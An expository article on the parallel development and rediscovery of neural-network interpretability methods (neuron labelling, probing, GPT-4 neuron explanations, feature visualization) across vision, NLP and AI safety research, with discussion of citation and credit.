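# Parallel rediscovery of interpretability methods in vision, language and AI safety research

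## Three research communities and what counts as rediscovery

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what neural networks have learned and how they get from an input to an output. Some methods search for the images that make one part of a network respond most strongly. Others train small classifiers to read information from a network's internal state, and still others change that state to see whether the output changes. Researchers in computer vision and natural language processing (NLP) developed many of these methods before 2021. Several then fell out of use and came back in the AI safety community, often under new names and sometimes without a citation to the earlier work.

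Researchers were curious about what networks learn before any of these groups existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn neurons that encode interpretable features of concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word, using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Because the search for whoever first had an idea tends to go back a long way, it is easier and more useful to ask what the people who revived a method knew about its history.

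### Neurons, directions and kinds of network

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its basic unit, the *neuron*, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, and adds up the results. In many networks, it then replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is the neuron's *activation*. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 1 and −0.5, the sum is 2 − 1.5, so the activation is 0.5. A *layer* is a set of neurons that process the previous layer's output in parallel. If a layer's three neurons output 0.5, 0 and 2, its activations form the vector (0.5, 0, 2).

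A *direction* is a way of combining the neurons of a layer, written as a vector with one entry per neuron. For the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), multiplying each entry by the matching activation and adding the results gives 0.3 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.9, which measures how strongly the layer's activations point that way. A single neuron is the special case in which every entry but one is zero. Directions matter because a concept may correspond to a direction even when no single neuron represents it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons *polysemantic* and suspected that they result from *superposition*, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons.

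*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the property of the input, and "neuron" or "direction" for whatever represents it. Otherwise two groups can both report finding a network's features when one has catalogued contents and the other has located vehicles.

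Most of the relevant experiments concern a handful of designs. A *word embedding* is a table that gives each word a vector. The vectors are learned from text so that words used in similar contexts end up close together, with "cat" nearer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". A *convolutional network*, the standard design for images through the 2010s, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, so a neuron for vertical edges responds to them wherever they appear. Later layers build on earlier ones. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining wheels in the lower part of its patch of the image with windows in the upper part. For text, researchers long used *recurrent networks*, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a single vector, the hidden state, at each step.

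The *transformer* has since replaced recurrent networks in most language work. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, and every layer then adds something to each token's vector. The part that moves information between positions is the *attention head*. Leaving out a rescaling step, a head adds to the vector xᵢ at position i the sum

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a fixed matrix that determines what information the head copies. Other sublayers, made of ordinary neurons, work on each position separately. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token: after "Barack", a high one for "Obama".

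### Vision, NLP and safety researchers

Vision researchers were the first of the modern groups. Barez and colleagues start their account of the deep learning period with Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2014 visualized what an image classifier called AlexNet had learned, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Such work was more a part of mainstream machine learning than language research was. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) cites a count of papers at ICML 2020, a leading general conference on machine learning. More than three times as many papers referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Vision researchers put much of their effort into saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. They usually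 used these maps to explain one decision at a time. A smaller line of work, much of it in the online journal *Distill*, focused on what individual neurons had learned to detect.

NLP researchers had a different reason to look inside neural networks. Older language systems used hand-chosen properties, such as parts of speech, as explicit inputs. Neural networks did away with these inputs, so much of the analysis examined how the networks captured the same linguistic concepts, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) explain in their survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. Focused studies of linguistic structure inside networks appeared from 2016, mostly on recurrent networks. In October 2018, three researchers in this area organized a workshop, BlackboxNLP, at one of the field's main conferences. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for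 NLP*, report 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups, and list machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as sources of inspiration. By 2020 the topic had its own track at the main ACL conferences, though Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick (2020), in *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP*, still found no common framework or methodology.

The best paper at that first workshop shows roughly what the community could do by then. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a language model's hidden state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They tracked when and where the model held that information. Then they used the classifiers' mistakes to adjust the hidden state towards the right answer, which improved the model's predictions of the text.

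The mechanistic interpretability community grew out of vision research. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group at OpenAI led by Chris Olah published the Circuits thread, a series of articles in *Distill* on InceptionV1. The opening article, *Zoom In*, proposed studying individual neurons and the weights between them. Olah and colleagues found they could tell from the weights how curve-detecting neurons work. Each neuron combines earlier, cruder curve detectors along an arc, with positive weights where the orientation matches and negative weights where it opposes. They could then set such weights by hand and get a similar detector.

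Several of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) opened a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread. It studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP neurons. Its best-known finding was the induction head, which helps a model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after A B A B A. An attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head, in the second layer, then finds a position whose previous token was A and copies the token there. The work was motivated by safety. Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering could explain harmful behavior in current models and perhaps anticipate problems in powerful future ones.

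The people who joined them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many arrived through MATS, a training program for AI alignment research that has run since 2021. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, where few NLP researchers would have seen them.

Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by their lead authors' background. They count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL community. This rule is workable but rough, because some researchers have ties to both communities. Yonatan Belinkov, a longtime organizer of BlackboxNLP, is also an author of the 2022 ROME paper on locating and editing facts in a language model, which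 mechanistic researchers read widely. The venues have also grown closer. BlackboxNLP (2025) listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics and ran a shared task on finding circuits.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this research from research on saliency maps, not from NLP. In posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe collect, he recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain who dismissed all interpretability research because saliency maps had disappointed him so badly. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to take a second look. The contrast was real in computer vision but much weaker once the community moved to language models, because NLP researchers had borrowed saliency maps only occasionally and had mostly studied internal representations all along.

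The term has since spread well beyond its first use, and Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four meanings. In the *narrow technical* sense, research is mechanistic if it explains a network's behavior through causal mechanisms among its internal representations. It has to show that something inside the network makes a difference to the output, and a correlation is not enough. The *broad technical* sense takes in any description of a model's internals, whether activations or weights. The *narrow cultural* sense covers whatever comes out of the mechanistic interpretability community, and the *broad cultural* sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models. Applied to a few kinds of study, the four come apart quickly:

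| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers test a model only on inputs and outputs | no | no | no | yes |
| NLP researchers train a classifier to read grammatical number from a hidden state | no | yes | no | yes |
| Giulianelli's group also changes the hidden state and measures the effect | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Anthropic researchers explain a prediction by induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
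| Anthropic researchers describe a direction only by the inputs that activate it | no | yes | yes | yes |

The third and fifth rows are the problem cases. In conversation, people may not call a 2018 study mechanistic even if it meets the strictest technical standard, yet they do use the word for a purely descriptive study from the right laboratory. Researchers also disagree about the strict standard. Some in causal interpretability want a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads fail that test too, because the explanation covers one step but not how the model recognizes the repeating pattern.

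Researchers are still trying to define "mechanistic interpretability." Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose reserving the term for explanations that are causal and falsifiable and that concern the model itself. Williams and colleagues also define it by causal mechanisms, but include earlier work from vision and NLP that has the same aim. But usage has broadened. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, a forum post for newcomers to AI safety, explains that the term once meant reverse engineering and now means any use of a model's internals to understand its behavior; the older goal is called "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. As of April 2026 the community had no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). A claim to have done the first mechanistic study of something may therefore be true under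 one definition and false under another, so readers need to know which is meant before calling it wrong.

### Kinds of rediscovery, and the evidence for each

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the mechanistic community moved into language models without engaging the researchers already working on them, and that it often reinvents their methods and rediscovers their findings. Some AI safety researchers have said much the same of their own colleagues, adding that old ideas came back under new names. Saphra had work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop and so writes as a participant. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, make a milder claim in a later survey, that people often treated the vision and NLP work as separate lines of research, although the questions were related and the techniques sometimes similar.

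"Rediscovery" covers several cases that should be judged differently. In an *unaware rediscovery*, people reproduce a method or finding without knowing that it exists. In an *acknowledged revival*, they take up an older method and cite it, which is unobjectionable. For example, at the 2018 workshop Andreas Krug and Sebastian Stober took techniques that had proved useful on image classifiers, including a search for the input that most strongly activates a given output, and applied them to a network that transcribes speech.

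*Renaming* means presenting an existing idea under a new term. It can accompany a rediscovery or a revival, and it can happen within a single community. Alishahi and colleagues found four names in use for training a classifier on a network's internal representations to see what information they hold: "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding". All four came from papers published in 2017 and 2018.

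*Separate work on the same question by different means* can look like rediscovery, but it isn't. In the 1990s C. Lee Giles and Christian Omlin extracted finite automata, simple machines that step from one state to another as each symbol comes in, from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues see a similarity to this in recent work on circuits in large language models. Both methods are used to find out what procedure a trained network carries out. But extracting an automaton produces a table of states and transitions, while circuit analysis produces a graph of the model's own components, so nobody could have obtained the later result by rerunning the earlier method.

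Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases: what the later paper cites, what its authors said there or elsewhere, and whether the two methods follow the same procedure. The last is the most objective, because it involves comparing the methods' inputs, computations and outputs while ignoring their names. This comparison can show that a method is old, but not whether the later paper's authors knew of the earlier work.

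Citations are weaker evidence on that point than they seem. Elhage and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that nobody had yet attempted a project comparable to the Circuits thread for language models. They had clearly read some NLP research. The same article credits a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg on word embeddings, models its term "skip-trigram" on the "skip-gram" of Tomas Mikolov's work on embeddings, and claims no novelty for its main conceptual points, many of which it says already appear in other papers. A reader from the BlackboxNLP community, whose workshop had met four times by then, might well take the sentence for ignorance. More likely, "comparable" meant recovering algorithms from weights, which few NLP researchers had tried. Whether that was a fair place to draw the line is disputed. Saphra and Wiegreffe hold that in language research the newcomers' goals and methods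 directly continued the existing field.

Authors may also know a literature and set it aside. *Zoom In* says that research on "disentangling" representations addresses essentially the problem of polysemantic neurons, but that it tends to concern a different kind of model. Some knowledge also passes through personal contact, which a search of reference lists alone could miss. The paper's acknowledgments thank Bruno Olshausen, whose 1996 work with David Field helped found sparse coding, from which today's sparse autoencoders descend.

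A citation can also credit the wrong source. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide attributed activation patching, which replaces an activation on one input with its value on another, to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and the other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. This is not an unaware rediscovery, because Nanda knew the method came from earlier work, but anyone who learned it from his guide would have learned the wrong history.

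Calling a rediscovery unaware therefore requires some positive evidence that the researchers didn't know of the earlier work, ideally their own statement. Circumstances can make ignorance more or less likely. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their review of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so it is quite believable that a student who entered the field through them had never heard of the earlier work. This is much weaker evidence about the community's founders, several of whom had been publishing on neural networks for years.

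## Network dissection and the automatic labelling of neurons

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the inputs that activate it most and name what they have in common. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had human raters do this for a network that classifies scenes, and the raters found neurons that responded to one kind of object, such as table lamps. But people label neurons slowly, and a label alone doesn't show how well it fits the neuron. A group at MIT automated the labeling for image networks in 2017, and OpenAI did so for a language model in 2023. OpenAI's method became the usual starting point for labeling the internal components of language models, so it is a good test of how much of the earlier work reached safety researchers.

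### Matching neurons to labeled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human observer with Broden, a large collection of labeled images. They merged five existing datasets to cover 1,197 concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

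In a convolutional network, each neuron produces a grid of activations, one per position in the image, called its activation map. Bau and colleagues computed these maps for every image in Broden. For each neuron they then set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded. They enlarged each map to the size of the labeled image and kept the region above the threshold. Finally, they compared this region with the pixels labeled "lamp", "grass" and so on, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

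IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Suppose a neuron is active on 120 pixels, a concept covers 100, and the two regions share 40. Together they cover 120 + 100 − 40 = 180 pixels, so the score is 40/180, or 0.22. Bau and colleagues added up the shared pixels and the combined pixels over the whole dataset before dividing. They counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, and if several concepts qualified, they kept the one with the highest score.

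That cut-off is lenient. If the neuron and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only eight. The cut-off is low because the threshold keeps only 0.5% of positions, so a neuron that fires only inside a concept covering 5% of the pixels can score at most 0.1. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Crowd workers also judged whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained here to classify scenes, people could interpret 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had few labels for the simple patterns found there. The automatic labels could also differ from people's view of what a neuron's images mainly had in common.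 For example, the algorithm labelled one neuron "chequered" that people called a window detector.

Labels like these are useful only if single neurons are sensible things to label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as individual ones. If so, the lamp neuron would not be special, because almost any direction in the layer would seem to stand for something. Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the layer's vector of 256 activations by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the axes and gives 256 new values, each a blend of the old ones. With only two neurons, a 45-degree rotation turns activations *a* and *b* into (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2. If *a* responded to lamps and *b* to water, the first new value responds to both. The rotation loses no information, so the next layer could undo it and the network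 would classify images exactly as before.

The number of distinct concepts with a detector nevertheless fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. So the neurons of this network matched human concepts much better than random directions did. The experiment didn't test directions chosen to fit a concept, which might match even better than the neurons.

### Combinations, formulas and sentences

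*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested such directions, building openly on Broden and the same scoring procedure. For each concept, it learned one weight per neuron and predicted the concept's location from the weighted sum of the thresholded activations. Network Dissection is the special case in which one neuron has weight 1 and the others 0, which makes the two methods easy to compare. On held-out images, combinations beat the best single neuron on average, by up to four times for some colors. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, performance peaked with 8 neurons for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. Many neurons also contributed to several concepts. These results are compatible with the finding that single neurons match concepts better than random directions do, because the combinations in *Net2Vec* were fitted to each concept.

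Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept to single neurons but labelled them with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The search begins with single concepts, adds one more at each step using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas. In an image network, one neuron that Network Dissection labels "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17 with the new label. The average IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

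Some of that gain is automatic, because a search that allows longer formulas still includes all the shorter ones. Better evidence comes from using the labels to predict mistakes. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed to the classification "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", as did several other networks trained on the same images. Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% mixed unrelated ones. Neurons of the second kind are polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues had described them a few months earlier.

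Mu and Andreas applied the same procedure to a language network, using 10,000 sentence pairs in place of images. The network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their concepts included common words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the two sentences. Many neurons tracked crude cues. One responded to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the network towards "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network give that answer wrongly. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher when a well-explained neuron was active (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, it tended to be lower (−0.60), because the neurons that were easiest to describe often used shortcuts.

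All these methods depended on a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) removed the list. Its system, MILAN, describes the image regions that activate a neuron most, looking for a phrase with high pointwise mutual information, log p(phrase | regions) − log p(phrase). The second term penalizes phrases that would suit almost any picture. A year later, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng's CLIP-Dissect avoided labeled pixels in another way. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to score how well each candidate word fits each image, then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024) uses language models to write the description and needs neither labeled concepts nor a specially trained describer.

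Automatic labeling has remained in use in vision, and research on logical formulas also continues. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users choose any concepts and use a segmentation model to mark them in the images. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that the step-by-step search can miss the best formula.

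### Neurons in language networks

Language researchers also began by inspecting neurons by hand. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2015 and 2016, Andrej Karpathy's and Jiwei Li's groups examined recurrent networks and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and by fixing its value they could make the network write positive or negative reviews.

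The discovery of the sentiment neuron didn't provide a general way to find others. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues developed one. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from all the neurons in a representation, then ranked the neurons by the absolute values of their weights in the probe. If three neurons have weights of 0.1, −2 and 0.4 for "verb", the second ranks first, with 80% of the total absolute weight (2 out of 2.5).

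A probe can spread its weight thinly over many neurons, so they trained it with two penalties. Writing θ for the weights, they minimized

prediction error + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The first pushes most weights to zero, so that a few neurons stand out. On its own it might keep one neuron from a correlated group and discard the rest, and the second penalty counteracts this. To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set neurons to zero and measured how much performance dropped. They applied the method to translation systems and language models. Determiners and conjunctions depended on a few neurons, while information about verbs and locations was spread over many more.

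They also had a method that needed no labels. They trained several networks on the same task and ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network, assuming that independently trained networks all learn what matters. Both methods picked out the same neurons for a word's position in the sentence.

The evidence for some of the linguistic rankings is weaker. In the English translation system, the probe identified parts of speech with 93.5% accuracy, but giving each word its most frequent tag reached 91.6%, so the probe may have relied largely on the identity of each word. For semantic tags the gap was wider, 90.1% against 84.2%.

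Dalvi and colleagues presented their work as filling a gap, since vision researchers had long studied individual neurons while language researchers mostly analyzed whole vectors. They cited several vision papers, but their review of related work leaves out the two closest to their ranking method. Pulkit Agrawal and colleagues had selected neurons by the size of a classifier's weights in 2014, and Fong and Vedaldi did the same earlier in 2018. The steps are very similar, including retraining the classifier on the selected neurons. But anyone who has trained a linear classifier might think of looking at its largest weights, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that Dalvi and colleagues had read either paper.

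Other NLP groups found neurons for syntax, bias and particular sequences of words. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that many of these studies confirmed their findings by intervening on the network, but few relied on interventions to find the neurons.

### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes, lay out the method, which has three steps:

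1. *Explain.* The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and took the 20 that activated a neuron most. They gave GPT-4 these texts with the activation at each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. *Simulate.* A second copy of GPT-4 received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. *Score.* The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

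A correlation measures whether the predicted activations rise and fall with the true ones, not whether their absolute sizes match. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, a prediction of 1, 1, 9 and 1 has a perfect correlation of 1.

Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. They compared this with the change from replacing every activation by the neuron's average:

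ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron could replace the real one, and 0 means that the description was no more useful than the neuron's average activation. Because this score took a lot of compute, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

Most of the descriptions were poor. OpenAI's summary of the project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Human descriptions did better than GPT-4's. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. They rose with the ability of the model writing the descriptions, so newer models may do better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, even a better model can't write a short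 description that fits.

The team therefore also tested directions. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the description better, and repeated the process. These directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the procedure optimized them for this score. Still, the result agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's finding in image networks five years earlier that directions fitted to a concept can do much better than single neurons.

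### Do the labels hold up?

A description based on a neuron's strongest activations can miss most of what the neuron does. Fong and Vedaldi warned about this in 2018 and proposed judging explanations by how well they account for the whole range of activations. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how misleading the strongest examples can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and found that the sentences in one dataset that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme. When they took the top sentences from another dataset, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. Directions made from several neurons had the same problem.

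Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the data, because each dataset contains only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English. If a neuron responds to a broad property of sentences, its strongest examples in a collection of film reviews might all be complaints about the acting, and a reader would label it as a neuron for such complaints. They recommended checking any proposed meaning on several datasets. OpenAI's explanation step used the top 20 texts from a single collection, although the team also scored descriptions on random texts.

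Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's labels directly in two ways. The first test treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about a concept and on no others. An error was either a text that matched the description but left the neuron inactive, or a text that activated the neuron without matching. The second test treated the description as a claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept, so changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second.

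High correlation scores and high error rates can occur together because the two tests measure different things. A simulator can score well on correlation by predicting roughly where a neuron's activations rise in a sample of text, whereas Huang and colleagues searched for counterexamples. Neither the correlation nor their first test shows what the neuron is for. In an example from OpenAI's summary, a neuron active on periods could be preparing the model to write a capital letter or counting sentences, and the same description would fit both.

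Huang and colleagues also objected that many of the best-scoring descriptions were too vague to tell which texts they covered. They suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English. Mu and Andreas had made much the same case for logical formulas in 2020. They argued that a formula has an exact meaning and a score grounded in the data, while a black-box model that writes explanations can itself be uninterpretable and error-prone.

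Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey how researchers have since changed the way they produce and test labels. Much of the labeling has moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which usually have fewer unrelated meanings, but the explaining step is often the same as in 2023. Simulation remains the most common test. Alternatives include asking a model whether a given text would activate the feature, and measuring how well the feature's activations separate texts that match the description from texts that don't. The strictest tests artificially strengthen a feature and check whether the model's output changes as the description predicts. Kopf and colleagues' method PRISM allows several descriptions for one feature, since even a well-written single description may be wrong.

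Some systems also make their own test cases. SASC, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, has a language model write new text to fit a description, then measures how much more this text activates the neuron than unrelated text does. It can label any function that turns text into a number, and its developers also used it on brain scans. MAIA, from MIT, works on image networks. It looks at the images that most activate a neuron, generates or edits images to test a guess about what the neuron responds to, and revises the guess over several rounds. If the original images all show a dog on grass, for example, editing them can show which of the two the neuron responds to. The *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a similar approach for language models, with explicit hypotheses, tests and a check by human experts.

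### Who credited whom

The vision papers built on one another and acknowledged it. Fong and Vedaldi used Bau's dataset, Mu and Andreas generalized Bau's procedure, and Bau and Andreas both later helped develop MILAN. Mu and Andreas also cited Dalvi's neuron ranking, so by 2020 one paper had brought the vision and language work together. OpenAI's project is harder to place in this lineage.

| Work | Form of the label | What the score compares | Networks |
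|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | one concept from a list | active region and labeled region | image |
| Mu and Andreas | formula over listed concepts | active inputs and inputs that satisfy the formula | image and language |
| Hernandez and colleagues | free text | phrase and active regions | image |
| Bills and colleagues | free text | predicted and true activations | language |

The four projects share a basic plan, which is to run a network on many inputs, see where a neuron is active, find a description and measure the fit. OpenAI's simulator, GPT-4, also has a counterpart in Network Dissection, where the pixels labeled "lamp" serve as a prediction of where a lamp neuron should be active. GPT-4 can make that prediction for any English description without labeled data. This was a real advance, and running the 2017 method on text could not have produced OpenAI's labels.

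OpenAI's summary misleadingly describes earlier work as people inspecting neurons by hand. It mentions no automatic method, although Network Dissection was six years old and Mu and Andreas had labeled neurons in a language network three years before. But a short announcement for general readers is poor evidence of what the researchers had read. Several of them knew the older neuron research at first hand. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh co-wrote *Zoom In*, and Ilya Sutskever had worked on the sentiment neuron. Their advisers seem to have been a narrower group, since the people thanked in the paper's acknowledgments for discussing the project's direction, including Chris Olah, Neel Nanda and Paul Christiano, came from alignment and mechanistic interpretability.

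The evidence fits a new method for an old question, developed by people who knew at least part of the earlier research, better than it fits an unaware rediscovery. Some of their findings had precedents, such as the advantage of fitted directions over neurons. Bolukbasi's warning about top examples, which applies to their method, also came before they built it.

Later accounts cover the vision history better than the language history. Feldhus and Kopf's survey, presented at the NLP community's BlackboxNLP workshop, credits Bau, Hernandez and others for the vision work and treats the work of Bills and colleagues as seminal for language models. It lists Mu and Andreas only under vision and doesn't cite Dalvi's 2018 paper. The survey's scope partly explains this omission, since Dalvi ranked neurons but didn't describe them in words. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025),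 a research agenda from outside the NLP community, cites the paper.

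## Feature visualization in images and in text

Most labeling methods use existing inputs, so they can only show how a neuron responds to the inputs in a particular collection. Since 2009, vision researchers have also been able to build an input that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. They call this technique *activation maximization* and the resulting images *feature visualizations*. The Circuits thread relied heavily on these images. Safety researchers largely stopped using the technique when they turned to language models, where it is much harder to apply.

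### Building an image for a neuron

Training changes a network's weights to suit its inputs. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and changes the input. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would raise the neuron's activation. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. If a(x) is the activation on image x, the aim is to find

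x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

and each step replaces x with

x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)]

R is a penalty, or *regularizer*, that is large for unnatural images, λ sets its strength, and η is the step size. For an active neuron with only two input pixels and weights of 1 and −0.5, the gradient without a penalty is (1, −0.5). A step of size 0.1 then brightens the first pixel by 0.1, darkens the second by 0.05 and raises the activation by 0.125. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image does, so the search takes many steps.

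Without a regularizer the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the neuron but never occurs in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, link these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a network err. They describe three kinds of remedy:

- *Frequency penalties* discourage differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They remove noise but also weaken real edges.
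- *Transformation robustness* means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up.
- *Learned priors* confine the search to images that a generative model can produce. These look the most realistic, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

Their own method combined random transformations with a change of coordinates. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. They rescaled these waves to have equal energy, then adjusted them instead of the pixels. They ran 2,560 steps per image. They couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also changed the final image.

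The article credits its predecessors in a timeline of earlier work, which attributes the core idea to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal in 2009. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman applied it to deep convolutional networks in 2013. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune produced unrecognizable images that classifiers labeled with high confidence, and introduced blurring. That same year, Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah and Mike Tyka at Google published DeepDream, which strengthens whatever a whole layer responds to in an image, and added small random shifts. Nguyen's group introduced image generators in 2016.

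Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued for optimizing images rather than only searching a dataset, because photographs mix the cause of an activation with things that merely accompany it. A neuron for dogs' eyes will respond to photographs of whole dogs, whereas an optimized image might show only eyes. But a single optimized image can also mislead. One of theirs suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they added a term that rewarded differences among a set of images, some of the images had no eyes, and the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it supported this interpretation, and included one of a spoon with a fur-like color and texture. Optimizing for another neuron produced images of cats, foxes and cars, an early example of what *Zoom In* later called a polysemantic neuron.

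### Do the images help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people learn anything from feature visualizations. Participants saw reference images for a neuron in InceptionV1, either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron strongly. In the first experiment, the ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

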